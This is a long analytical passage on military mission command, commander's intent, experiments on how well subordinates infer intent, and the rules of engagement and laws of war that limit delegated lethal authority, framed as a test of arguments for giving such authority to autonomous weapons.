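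Modern networks make it easier to give in to that urge. Hill and Niemi describe a trend towards what they half-jokingly call "O3", short for omnipresence, omniscience and omnipotence. Communications let a senior commander be present everywhere, sensors let him see the battle, and precision weapons let him strike from a distance. He may feel able to run a fight he would once have had to leave to someone else. Lythgoe considers most attempts to give higher headquarters a better picture fruitless or even harmful, partly because junior commanders have to spend their time supplying it with information.

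Hill and Niemi are less worried. They argue that technology can reverse the usual assumption behind mission command, that the person on the spot should decide because knowledge of the battle gets worse as it travels upwards. A distant headquarters may detect electronic signals and cyber activity that no soldier at the front can perceive. Knowing what is happening is also different from understanding why and what to do about it, and few officers excel at such understanding. Hill and Niemi want each decision made by whoever understands the situation best and can still decide in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away.

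They call their alternative "flexive command". Control moves down to subordinates when decisions must be fast, communications are poor or many operations run at once, and up when strategic risk is high or problems are complex. They accept that a unit cut off from its superiors needs mission command. But they expect autonomous systems to move meaningful control upwards, because a junior leader could not intervene fast enough in a group of machines coordinating at machine speed. Hepworth and colleagues, by contrast, treat such machines as a reason to delegate more.

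### Israel in 1956 and 1967

Lythgoe agrees that the US Army controls its units too tightly, but he doesn't think it should delegate as much as possible. His opponents include Donald Vandergriff, a long-standing advocate of Auftragstaktik, and Major Thomas Rebuck, who defined mission command in 2015 as decentralising decisions "down to the lowest possible echelon". Lythgoe calls this hyper-decentralisation, and his main historical evidence against it comes from Israel.

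In the 1950s the Israeli army adopted German tactical ideas. Israel had enemies on several sides and too little territory to retreat into, so a quick war of movement suited it. The army then delegated even more than the Germans had. During the Suez Crisis of 1956, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, guided by little more than mission orders and their commander's intent. Only some succeeded. The brigades failed to support one another, and friendly fire was widespread. Israel won, but its commanders concluded that they had given the brigades too much freedom.

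In the Six-Day War of 1967, divisions made sure that their brigades supported one another, and a higher headquarters coordinated the divisions. The results were far better. The tightness of control still varied. Israel Tal's division improvised its way along the Mediterranean coast, and its advance ended up only vaguely resembling his plan. Ariel Sharon's division attacked the Egyptian stronghold at Umm-Qatef under close control. Lythgoe credits both commanders with adapting the method to the fight they faced.

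Comparing the 1956 and 1967 wars can't isolate the effect of command. They were eleven years apart, and Israel began the second by destroying most of Egypt's air force on the ground, which would have helped Israel's army under almost any command system. The friendly fire of 1956 is stronger evidence because it is fairly directly connected to a lack of coordination. A brigade can act sensibly on its commander's intent and still shoot at another brigade that is doing the same, if neither knows where the other is. Armies that delegate lethal decisions therefore have to consider how those decisions interact as well as whether each one is sound.

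Lythgoe explains such failures more generally. A commander's intent and the shared understanding around it depend on a forecast of how the battle will go. As events depart from the forecast, each subordinate adapts to what he can see, and their understandings of the battle diverge. Lythgoe therefore argues that someone has to keep renewing the shared understanding, and he rejects General Martin Dempsey's claim, in a 2012 paper, that shared intent lets scattered units perform as though someone were coordinating them centrally.

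Lythgoe proposes a repeating cycle to do this, in which the commander coordinates the force with the fewest controls the situation allows and passes on his intent and mission orders. Subordinates then use their initiative and report what they have done so that the commander can coordinate the force again. Reporting is essential, and Lythgoe complains that junior leaders too often mistake it for micromanagement.

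The German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940 is an example of the cycle. Heinz Guderian's panzer corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing extensively. One of his three divisions broke through, and that night its commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pressed on without orders. This was within Guderian's intent, but it left the division in a narrow strip of ground with no tanks while the French gathered theirs for a counterattack. When Guderian learned of the danger, he raced back to the river and sent a tank regiment across, which reached a key ridge just before the French. Kirchner's initiative created the opportunity, and Guderian's quick coordination kept it from becoming a disaster.

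Those who want more delegation can reasonably reply that a warning against too much of it addresses the less common fault. Lythgoe himself says that American commanders overcontrol, and Townsend and Milley described an army that delegates too little. The critics doubt the Army's willingness to change, too. In 2012 Tom Guthrie asked in the title of an article whether it had "the stomach" for what mission command really required. The critics could also dispute the lesson of 1956. Under the Army's 2012 manual, units with mission orders should coordinate with their neighbours as well as their superiors, so brigades that fail to do so are practising mission command badly.

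The Army's favourite examples support delegation. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their landing zones. Small groups attacked any German or Italian forces they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. Some German reports overestimated their number tenfold. In 2003, American armoured columns drove into Baghdad in what soldiers called "thunder runs". David Perkins, who commanded a brigade there, attributed their success to superiors who gave clear intent, trusted their subordinates and accepted responsibility for the risks.

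Both stories come from a manual that promotes mission command, and its writers had no reason to pick failures. The paratroopers also had to act alone because nobody could coordinate them. Sicily is good evidence that soldiers should know how to act alone, but it doesn't show that a commander who can coordinate them should refrain from doing so. Lythgoe has the better argument on that point, although his critics may well be right about which mistake the US Army makes more often.

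### Delegation to people who have proved themselves

Official doctrine is closer to Lythgoe's position than to his opponents', because it makes delegation depend on the situation. Delegation also depends on the subordinate. Under the 2019 manual, leaders generally give more direction until they are satisfied that a subordinate understands the task and the expected standard, and can work within the commander's intent. They then allow more freedom as their confidence grows.

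Commanders gain that confidence by putting subordinates in situations where they must make decisions and live with the consequences, preferably in training, where mistakes do little harm. They observe leaders one and two levels below them, and they tolerate honest errors. Some subordinates turn out to need a lot of guidance, while others work best with almost none. Skill and courage alone are not enough. The manual quotes Genghis Khan's remark that his bravest officer was unfit for high command because he never felt hunger or thirst on a march and assumed that his soldiers didn't either.

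Lythgoe objects to setting the level of control by trust. He argues that uncertainty in battle makes delegation necessary, and that a commander's distrust of his lieutenants doesn't make the battle less uncertain. Such a commander is at a severe disadvantage, and extra controls won't fix it. The objection is fair as far as winning is concerned, but the need to delegate doesn't improve an untested lieutenant's judgment. The Army's answer is to test lieutenants and build trust before the fighting starts.

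This narrows the first premise of the argument from precedent. In American doctrine, usefulness alone does not justify delegation, even when communications are poor and events move fast. The commander should also have grounds to believe that this particular subordinate will use the freedom well.

The Army recognizes that in a large war, units are reassigned so quickly that a commander may receive a company he has never seen before. He then has to assume basic competence until events prove otherwise, which he can do because the company's soldiers have learned the same doctrine, trained to the same standards and use the same professional language as his own.

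## What a commander's intent contains and how subordinates use it

A commander and a subordinate who have never met depend heavily on that common training, because a written intent is too short to explain much. Besides the purpose, key tasks and end state, some American commanders state how much risk they will accept. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, quotes the British Field Marshal William Slim, who issued many orders under his own name but said he always wrote the intention paragraph himself.

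### The parts of an intent statement

The company commander at the bridge might have written the statement below for his lieutenant. The last column lists what he left out.

| Part | His wording | What he left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The battalion attacks at first light and needs the fuel this column is carrying." | Whether the battalion also needs the bridge |
| Key tasks | "Secure the bridge, keep enemy patrols away from it and guide the vehicles across." | What to do if the column takes another route |
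| End state | "By dark the column is over the river with its loads intact, and your platoon is ready to move." | Whether anyone should guard the bridge after that |
| Acceptable risk | "I accept that the road behind you will be unwatched. I do not accept losing the fuel trucks." | How many casualties in the platoon the fuel would justify |

He could have answered some of these questions in a longer statement, but trying to cover every case would have meant returning to detailed command. The lieutenant has to fill the gaps from what she knows of him and of the army. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence scientists whose theory Stewart applies, compare intent to an iceberg. The tip is the explicit intent, which the commander puts into words. The much larger part below the waterline is implicit and consists of personal, military and cultural expectations that he assumes his subordinates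 share.

Pigeau and McCann also hold that only some of the ways to solve a military problem are legal, ethical and professional, and that the commander's intent includes only some of those. The lieutenant could deny enemy patrols cover at the ford by burning down the village beside it. Her commander didn't rule this out in writing because he assumed she would never consider it.

Risk is hard to state concisely. *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, by Shafley, a US Navy captain who commanded a destroyer squadron, uses as its model a letter that Admiral Chester Nimitz wrote before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In five sentences, Nimitz told two subordinate admirals when to commit their forces. Shafley summarizes the letter as an instruction not to attack unless they knew they could win, and he admits that he and his colleagues struggled to be as clear in their own exercises.

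The method is the part of the intent most likely to cause trouble. American commanders in the 1990s learned to include it between the purpose and the end state. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000), Shattuck, an Army officer who taught at West Point, and Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, found that officers often made the method very specific, laying down a path from the start of the operation to its end, sometimes with a contingency plan for an obstacle they expected. Such a description doesn't help a subordinate once something unexpected blocks the path. Shattuck and Woods wanted commanders to mark out a range of acceptable solutions instead.

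Real intent statements from the same period also included little about purpose. In the early 1990s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues collected 35 of them from brigade and battalion exercises at the US National Training Center. Klein sorted the contents into seven categories: the higher-level purpose, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, key decisions, constraints, and "anti-goals" (outcomes to avoid). Stewart reports that 34 of the statements described the desired outcome but only eight mentioned higher-level goals, although the Army expected commanders to understand the plan two levels up. More than a third of the content described the plan, which the officers had already set out elsewhere in their orders.

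Klein suspected that the exercises had distorted the result, because no division or corps took part and there was little higher purpose to pass on. Stewart offers another explanation, that commanders who expected subordinates to follow the plan closely saw less need to explain its context. Either way, an officer who received one of the other 27 statements would have had to look elsewhere for the higher purpose, or guess it.

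### From a failed plan to a new decision

When the dispatch rider brings news of the diversion, the lieutenant has to reason through five steps:

1. **Notice that an assumption behind the order is false.** Her commander assumed that the column would use the bridge. She has to recognise that the column has changed its route and isn't merely running late.
2. **Ask what the order was for, one and two levels up.** The company commander wanted the column across the river. The battalion commander wanted its fuel for the morning attack.
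3. **Find an action that still serves the purpose.** Covering the ford would do so, provided the platoon can march five kilometres before the trucks arrive.
4. **Judge whether the action exceeds her authority.** She might be entering another unit's area or giving up ground that the battalion needs. Leaving a section at the bridge would reduce the second danger.
5. **Report.** Her commander needs to know where she has gone, why, and what she has left uncovered.

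The demanding reading of the second premise requires a machine to complete the same steps.

Woods and two other researchers, studying nuclear power plants, found that operators failed in two opposite ways. Some kept following a procedure by rote after it no longer fit the situation. Others adapted, but without the knowledge they needed to do it well. The lieutenant would make the first mistake by staying at the bridge until eight just because she was ordered to. She would make the second by marching everyone to the ford without considering what else the battalion might need the bridge for.

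A subordinate needs more justification the further she moves from her order. If she puts a machine gun on a hill instead of in a house, she is only choosing a method, which her commander has already left to her. That choice takes professional skill, but she doesn't have to reinterpret anything.

If she moves to the ford, she departs from her assigned task of securing a bridge, but she does so for the same reason she was given that task. The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), allows this by giving subordinates authority to "adjust their assigned tasks" as well as to decide how to carry them out. Moltke allowed it too, but Lythgoe notes that he also thought it a serious matter to give up a settled plan for an unprepared one without the most pressing need.

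Suppose instead that the rider tells her the column has turned back and the battalion has cancelled its attack. No crossing now needs protection, at the bridge or anywhere else. If she withdraws, she is abandoning the task because its purpose has lapsed. This can be harder to judge than a departure, because she must be confident that nobody above her has a further use for the bridge, and she has no new task that obviously serves the old purpose to check her answer against. The stakes are also higher if the task involves an attack. If she had been about to assault a patrol on the far bank only so that the trucks could pass, going ahead would now risk lives on both sides for a result that nobody needs.

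### Learning how a commander thinks

A subordinate can't take these steps with the written statement alone. Shared training gives her the vocabulary and a sense of what is feasible, such as how long a platoon takes to cover five kilometres with its weapons. She learns which risks her commander dislikes through personal acquaintance. According to *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014), soldiers come to understand implicit intent slowly, through training and experience, and usually while making mistakes on the job.

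Armies try to speed this up before an operation. In a back-brief, the subordinate explains her own plan to the commander, who can correct any misunderstanding. Rehearsals reveal problems between units that each leader would miss when studying her own part. During his squadron's exercises, Shafley's staff repeatedly refined the format of their written orders, but he still summarised each order for the other commanders in plain conversation. He concluded that the order was for watchstanders and planners, while the intent was for commanders.

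Shattuck and Woods recommend testing intent against hypothetical situations, because subordinates often have to apply it later and in a different context from the one in which the commander stated it. Before the lieutenant leaves, the company commander could ask her what she will do if the column doesn't come. He would learn more from her answer than from a promise that she had understood, and it might remind him to mention whether the battalion needs the bridge.

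### Sedan, May 1940

The German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan depended on this kind of preparation, and on more central planning than admirers of Auftragstaktik tend to mention. Despite the rehearsals, Guderian's chief of staff issued a detailed order when the corps reached the river on 12 May, and the divisions wrote their own orders. Lythgoe points out that the 1st Panzer Division's order even included a table coordinating its supporting fire, which critics of central control would object to.

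By the evening of 13 May, Kirchner's 1st Panzer Division, in the centre, was several kilometres into the French rear, while the French 55th Infantry Division had held back the German attacks on either side. Kirchner pressed on that night without orders, knowing that Guderian wanted armoured formations to have "the green light to the very end of the road" once they had broken loose.

In terms of the five steps, Kirchner saw that events in his sector had gone better than planned and found an action that served his commander's purpose. But Guderian's maxim set a direction and no limit on risk, so Kirchner could follow it faithfully and still leave his division exposed, with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks.

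Guderian was forward with the division the next morning when German reconnaissance reported the French tanks, so he learned of the danger early enough to rush a tank regiment over the river. Kirchner could not have done this on his own initiative, because only the corps could decide to send those tanks across first.

The evidence for Guderian's intent comes from his memoirs, which Lythgoe uses alongside Karl-Heinz Frieser's history of the campaign. A general writing after a famous victory had little reason to say that a successful subordinate had misunderstood him. The maxim also sounds more like a standing belief than a paragraph from the order for the crossing. If so, Kirchner acted largely on implicit intent, which he could infer only because he knew Guderian's way of fighting.

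### How shared understanding decays

Guderian could rescue Kirchner because he saw how far events had moved from the plan. Lythgoe starts from this sort of divergence in arguing that shared understanding has to be renewed. Supporters of decentralisation often point out that battle soon makes detailed controls obsolete. Lythgoe replies that intent rests on the same forecast as those controls, so it has the same "short half-life in combat".

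The parts of an intent statement probably become outdated at different rates. At the bridge, the key tasks were obsolete by early afternoon, but the battalion still needed the fuel. A subordinate who knows the purpose can often work out new tasks, which is the main reason for telling her. Lythgoe's claim is more convincing about coordination, because subordinates can understand the purpose without knowing what the others have decided. Suppose a second platoon, guarding the road south of the bridge, has the same intent and hears the same news. Both lieutenants sensibly march to the ford, and nobody watches the river anywhere else. They may also arrive at dusk from different directions without expecting each other.

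This is why Lythgoe insists on reporting. When the radio fails, the commander can't update the common picture, and his subordinates know less and less about one another when they most need initiative. Shattuck and Woods describe a similar difficulty even with working communications. When something unexpected happens, the distant commander needs information from the people on the spot just when they are busiest. If he has explained his intent well beforehand, they can spend more attention on the problem and less on keeping him informed. Lythgoe puts more weight on reporting than Shattuck and Woods do, although both arguments allow for a short report once the subordinate has acted.

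Lythgoe supports his claim with reasoning and examples from battles, but he does not measure how fast shared understanding declines. The rate presumably varies a great deal. A platoon holding a quiet bridge may share its commander's understanding of the situation for hours, while a panzer division in a breakthrough may lose it overnight.

### Experiments on inferring intent

Shattuck tested how well subordinates understood their commander's intent in four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander and his staff turned a brigade order into a battalion order that included his intent. His four company commanders then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to him. These steps followed normal planning, so the company commanders had all the usual opportunities to learn what he wanted.

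An investigator then studied the orders and wrote two unexpected scenarios for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough information to guide a decision in both cases. The battalion commander first said how he expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on videotape, and the battalion commander judged from the tapes whether their responses matched his intent.

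Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, making 32 episodes, and the battalion commanders counted 17 as matches, or 53 per cent. Shattuck and Woods discarded six of these matches. In three, the company commander had given the expected answer only because he misread the information. In the other three, his decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander had accepted it because he was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent.

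On the tapes, the successful company commanders began by establishing where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the intent. Some stuck to their assigned mission after a major event nearby had put the battalion's larger aim at risk, so they failed at the first of the five steps. Others refused to act until they had more information. One ordered a move that his company could not have finished in the time available, a mistake at the third step that better knowledge of tactics would have prevented.

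The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that longer service led to better matches. But with only sixteen company commanders, he could easily have missed a modest effect.

Stewart objects to the way the study measured success. He borrows a distinction from David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two American scholars of command, between "problem solving" armies, whose commanders want subordinates to arrive at a particular solution, and "problem bounding" armies, whose commanders set limits and accept any solution within them. Shattuck asked whether the company commanders had reached their superior's solution, but they might have chosen a different one that served his intent equally well. The three decisions along "the right lines" look like examples of this, and Stewart suspects some of the 15 responses the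 battalion commanders rejected were too.

This is a strong objection to treating the 34 per cent as a rate of obedience to intent. Many commanders would welcome a better answer than their own from a subordinate. But the figure still matters as a measure of predictability. A battalion commander who can guess what all four companies will do can coordinate them even without a radio, and in this study he would have guessed wrong about half the time by his own count. The sample was small and nobody was under fire. Combat would probably have made the reasoning harder. Anyone comparing a machine with a human subordinate should not assume that the human infers intent reliably.

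Armies may also differ in what they expect subordinates to infer. Stewart cites a survey in which A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the designated task, the designated purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them. More than 80 per cent of the British officers chose intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose intent, and the rest split about equally between task and purpose. Stewart considers any interpretation speculative, partly because the two groups may have understood "intent" differently, which would itself be a problem when a British captain served under an American colonel.

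In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had participants in a simulated law enforcement task rank possible courses of action. They used the correlation between rankings to measure how similarly people interpreted the intent. This partly meets Stewart's objection, because a ranking gives partial credit to someone who weighs the options much as the leader does but ranks a different one first. The results supported the idea that people interpret intent more similarly when the leader's values are explicit. The sentence about not losing the fuel trucks may therefore be more useful to the lieutenant than another line about the plan.

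*Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) describes a 2006 peace-enforcement exercise with the Singapore Armed Forces in which staff officers instead judged whether statements about the situation were true or false. This method separates people who understand the situation from those who tend to agree with whatever they read. It might have identified the three company commanders in Shattuck's study who gave the expected answer for the wrong reason.

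Orvis and colleagues tested a way to help subordinates understand their leader's intent. They gave 166 soldiers in 49 small teams a pocket card for discussing "what if" questions. One member of each team acted as company commander and led a conversation of 45 to 75 minutes about two scenarios, one tactical and one social. In a sample scenario for the card, a deployed soldier was having marital problems and a comrade had seen his wife flirting in a bar, which suggests that implicit intent extends well beyond tactics. The subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leader's significantly better after the conversation than before, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

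The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from any long conversation with the leader, or partly from answering similar questions twice. Some teams were strangers grouped at random for the session. If they did come to understand one another better in about an hour, an army can build some of this understanding quickly. But the researchers measured agreement on a questionnaire straight after the discussion, and did not test whether the soldiers would make better decisions weeks later, when a plan had failed and they could not reach their leader.

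## What lethal authority human subordinates actually receive

Mission command lets subordinates choose how to carry out their commander's intent, but armies regulate killing through separate instruments. A lieutenant who knows exactly what her commander wants may still have no authority to shoot the people in her way. The first premise of the argument from precedent, that armies rightly delegate lethal decisions to subordinates who act on intent, confuses the choice of method with the authority to kill. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish the two in their guidance on authorities. A commander's permissions and restrictions set the "left and right limits" of his freedom of action, and his superiors' intent helps him decide what to do within those limits.

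### Rules of engagement and self-defence

Rules of engagement are directives on when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army reference for military lawyers, traces them to law, national policy and the needs of the mission. Policy can make them much stricter than the law. For instance, a government may put a lawful target off limits because it fears escalation or wants to influence opinion abroad.

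American rules of engagement start with a standing document from 2005, which commanders adapt to each theatre and mission. An infantryman usually sees only a pocket card. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, the card has to fit within his commander's rules, which fit within those of the next commander up, and Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, counted as many as nine levels at which commanders elaborate on the standing rules.

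The standing rules, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in part after a freedom-of-information request, are permissive by design. Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved its approval. This partly supports the argument from precedent, since a junior commander doesn't need specific permission for every shot. But he can only tighten the rules he receives. He has to ask for them to be loosened, and some measures need approval from a theatre commander, the Secretary of Defense or the President.

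The rules give soldiers two main grounds for opening fire. The first is status. Once a competent authority has declared a force hostile, soldiers may attack its members on sight, except those who are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. Few people have the authority to make that declaration, and they rank far above a platoon leader, who still has to recognise members of the hostile force.

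The second ground is conduct. A unit commander always keeps the right and the obligation to defend his unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Soldiers at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts they have at the time. The *Operational Law Handbook* adds that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a private may have to decide what a stranger is about to do. He may respond with more force than the attacker used, but no more than a decisive response requires. His commander can restrict his individual right to fire in self-defence while he is acting as part of the unit.

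### Weapons control statuses and target approval

Air defence crews have very little time to identify an aircraft, so their commanders set in advance how certain they must be before they fire. There are three weapons control statuses:

| Status | When the crew may fire | An aircraft that nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew holds fire unless the aircraft attacks or a superior orders the shot. |
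| Weapons tight | Only at targets positively identified as hostile | The crew holds fire, but may still defend itself. |
| Weapons free | At any target not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire if the rules of engagement allow it. |

Some writers propose settings for autonomous weapons similar to the weapons control statuses given to human crews. Whoever sets a crew's status takes on part of the crew's judgment. Under weapons free, a commander has accepted a higher risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft, perhaps because no friendly ones should be in the area, but a crew that recognised an airliner would still have no right to attack it. U.S. Air Force doctrine allows commanders to delegate authority over the status down to the tactical level, so the person who sets it may be fairly junior.

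Planned strikes usually involve more people. During the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, a strike needed a legal review as well as a commander's military judgment, according to an account by the former naval officer Doyle Hodges discussed in Lawfare. In the counterinsurgency campaigns that followed, rules of engagement for American officers specified in great detail when a commander had to take part in a lethal decision that might harm civilians, and the officer who found the target often couldn't approve the attack.

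### Limits that no commander can lift

The law of armed conflict applies under all these instruments. Distinction requires soldiers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and spare civilians.

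Soldiers remain bound by these rules when they fire in self-defence during an armed conflict. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024), Chris De Cock, formerly a senior military lawyer for the European Union, criticises NATO's targeting doctrine for putting combat engagements and self-defence under national law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, however, defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

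De Cock uses a shooting near Basra in March 2003 to illustrate the confusion. An Iraqi man approached a British checkpoint throwing rocks, and the commander failed to persuade him to stop. Soldiers shot the man dead and accidentally killed their own commander. Britain's Attorney General explained the decision not to prosecute by saying they had acted to defend the commander. The legal scholar Charles Garraway objected that, in a war between states, the soldiers' right to use lethal force depended on whether the man was a combatant or a civilian taking part in the fighting. A soldier has perhaps a second to choose the right question, and asking whether someone is dangerous may lead to a different answer from asking whether he is a lawful target.

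Many American soldiers make a similar mistake, thinking that self-defence is their legal justification for using force in armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) attributes this partly to the wording of the standing rules.

### A patrol meets armed men

A sergeant is leading ten American soldiers along a valley road during a counterinsurgency campaign. He has orders to keep the road safe so that farmers can reach the district market on Friday, and his company commander has left the method to him. His rules of engagement give him much less discretion. Nobody has declared any local group hostile, so the patrol may fire only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Only the battalion commander may approve mortar fire near houses. At dusk, the patrol finds six men with rifles at a roadblock. Two are wearing police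 jackets, but insurgents in the district have stolen police uniforms before.

The sergeant's choices of method include putting his soldiers behind cover, having the interpreter call out, asking headquarters to check with the police station, and leaving by another path. Then one of the men raises his rifle. The sergeant has to decide whether the man means to shoot or is only frightened by strangers in the half-light, and headquarters cannot decide for him in time. If he is wrong, he may kill a policeman or lose one of his own soldiers.

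The sergeant can't declare the six men a hostile force, and he can't order mortar fire beside the houses. If the men turn out to be police and insurgents attack them, he might not even have authority to protect them. Defending designated foreign forces counts as collective self-defence, which only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise under the standing rules. They may well have done so before the patrol set out, but the sergeant couldn't grant himself that authority just because the purpose of his mission seemed to require it.

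No one, not even the President, could make it lawful to shoot the men after they had surrendered, to kill one who was wounded and had stopped fighting, or to attack men the sergeant knew were ordinary police taking no part in hostilities.

The sergeant may never be sure who they are. In July 2023 the Pentagon announced a legal duty to presume people are civilians unless the available information indicates they are lawful targets. Duke University's *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) defends the older American position that no such presumption existed, partly because a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. That objection has some force in a fast battle, but the Pentagon described the presumption as a starting point for military judgment, so the sergeant would still have to weigh the jackets, the stolen uniforms and the raised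 rifle.

If his radio fails, he can move the patrol to another crossing when the farmers change their route, just as the lieutenant at the bridge could move to the ford, but he can't relax his rules of engagement on the theory that his commander would have done so. The case for delegating lethal judgment to machines relies heavily on jammed links. Among people, losing contact is a reason to let a subordinate change the plan, but it doesn't expand his authority to kill.

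Intent can still affect the decision to fire, but it cannot authorize fire that the rules don't permit. If the sergeant's soldiers kill policemen on Wednesday, farmers may stay away from the market on Friday, so the purpose of his order gives him a strong reason to wait even when the rules would let him shoot.

In a war between large armies, the sergeant would have more freedom. The enemy's army would have been declared hostile, so he could attack its soldiers as soon as he recognised them. His commander's intent would then help him decide which lawful targets to attack and when.

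### Refusing an order and holding fire

A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that a person of ordinary sense and understanding would know to be unlawful. American military judges applied this standard to Lieutenant William Calley, who claimed he had been following orders when he killed Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. The threshold is high because armies want soldiers to presume their orders are lawful. Someone who refuses a doubtful order risks punishment if a court later finds it lawful.

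In October 1956 an Israeli Border Police commander ordered his men to shoot anyone who broke a curfew in a group of Arab villages. Many labourers were still out at work and hadn't heard about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, policemen killed nearly fifty people who were coming home. Some officers under the same order let villagers through. An Israeli court convicted several of the killers and ruled that such an order has a black flag of illegality flying over it. The officers who let villagers through disobeyed their commander's order and probably his intent as well, so a good understanding of what he wanted would have made matters worse.

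A soldier may also hold fire when he has permission to shoot. The *Operational Law Handbook* advises but does not require American forces to try to calm a threatening situation if time and circumstances allow. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. The law did not protect the man, but Orwell couldn't bring himself to see him as an enemy at that moment.

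The freedom to hold fire has limits, because a unit commander has a duty to defend his soldiers, and a soldier must obey a direct and lawful order to fire. Within those limits, human subordinates can prevent killing that both the rules and their commander would allow, so an army that delegates to people gets this restraint along with their initiative, whether or not it planned to.

### Compliance in fast ground combat

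All these safeguards work best when soldiers have time to think. In *Improving Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in an Era of Maneuver War* (2025), Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army officer, and his former student Tyler Smotherman argue that the usual balance between military necessity and humanity suits the detached process of choosing targets for artillery and aircraft better than the split-second decisions of ground combat.

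*Combined Arms Maneuver, Mission Command, and the Challenge of LOAC Implementation* (Corn, 2024), a summary written with Smotherman, connects compliance with the law of armed conflict directly to mission command. Its example is an Israeli ground offensive in southern Lebanon, which looked likely at the time. Planners could assess the targets of an air campaign deliberately, but once ground forces went in, companies, platoons and squads would be acting on mission-type orders, and compliance would depend on leaders "from colonel to corporal". Corn and Smotherman suggest that lawyers' heavy involvement in counterinsurgency may have hidden how much always depended on these leaders.

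They mainly criticize legal education. They think the principle of "humanity" is too vague for an instructor to teach a corporal much about applying it under fire, beyond telling enemies from civilians. They would build training around what military necessity does and does not justify, and around an expanded version of the duty of "constant care" in Additional Protocol I. Leaders would learn to look continually for feasible ways to reduce the risk to civilians without compromising the mission.

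Like mission command, the proposal gives the corporal an aim and expects him to find the means with initiative and creativity. It would probably be easier to teach as a habit than an abstract balance would be. But "feasible" and "without compromising the mission" don't settle the hardest question, how much extra danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians. Corn and Smotherman claim that their approach would significantly reduce needless suffering and destruction. They support this with a survey of recent wars and with legal and ethical argument, but a trial comparing units trained in the two ways would be a much better test.

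In *Empowering Army Leaders*, Major Matthew Smith, an Army lawyer, reports that brigade lawyers at the US National Training Center are rarely in the tactical command posts that control much of the fight. He expects poor communications and attacks on headquarters to make legal advice even scarcer in a major war. He wants officers trained to apply the law without a lawyer involved between detecting a target and firing on it, and considers their current legal training insufficient for this.

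Lawyers disagree about how many limits should remain in such a war. De Cock would keep a basic rule authorising attacks on declared hostile forces and put any other restrictions in the operation plan. *Rules of Engagement in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024), an earlier Lieber Institute article by another writer, predicts that rules of engagement will remain important because a government fighting another great power would need them to keep the war limited. That seems likely, at least where escalation is a danger, because even a very permissive government would want to decide for itself whether a captain may fire across a nuclear power's border.

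Modirzadeh (2025) is more critical of the whole effort to prepare the law for large wars. Drawing on doctrine, planning documents and conversations with military lawyers, she describes an American project to restate the law on terms its proponents think feasible in an existential conflict. If those terms are looser, junior leaders will have more lethal discretion and fewer outside checks on how they use it.

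American policy has moved in that direction. In a 2025 speech Hegseth promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters" and an end to what he called stupid rules of engagement. The Army also left its once-mandatory law of war training to commanders' discretion, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Dispensing with mandatory law of war training in U.S. Army is ‘dangerous’*. Corn objected in Military Times (2025) that treating compliance as optional contradicts the responsibility of command, which has been a foundation of the legal privilege to fight since the Hague Convention of 1899. A commander can be liable for crimes he failed to prevent or punish. Corn's objection is especially strong if he and Smith are right that junior leaders will have to apply the law alone.

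### How much lethal judgment armies delegate

The first premise is true only in a narrower form. Armies mostly delegate tactics within limits on lethal force that someone else has set. The sergeant didn't choose who counted as an enemy, when mortars could fire near houses, or what the law protected. But he had to decide whether a particular man was about to shoot. An officer in a larger war may also have to decide whether destroying a machine gun in a farmhouse justifies the expected harm to the family in the cellar. These are lethal judgments, not just tactical ones, and armies delegate more of them as the fighting becomes faster and the rules looser.

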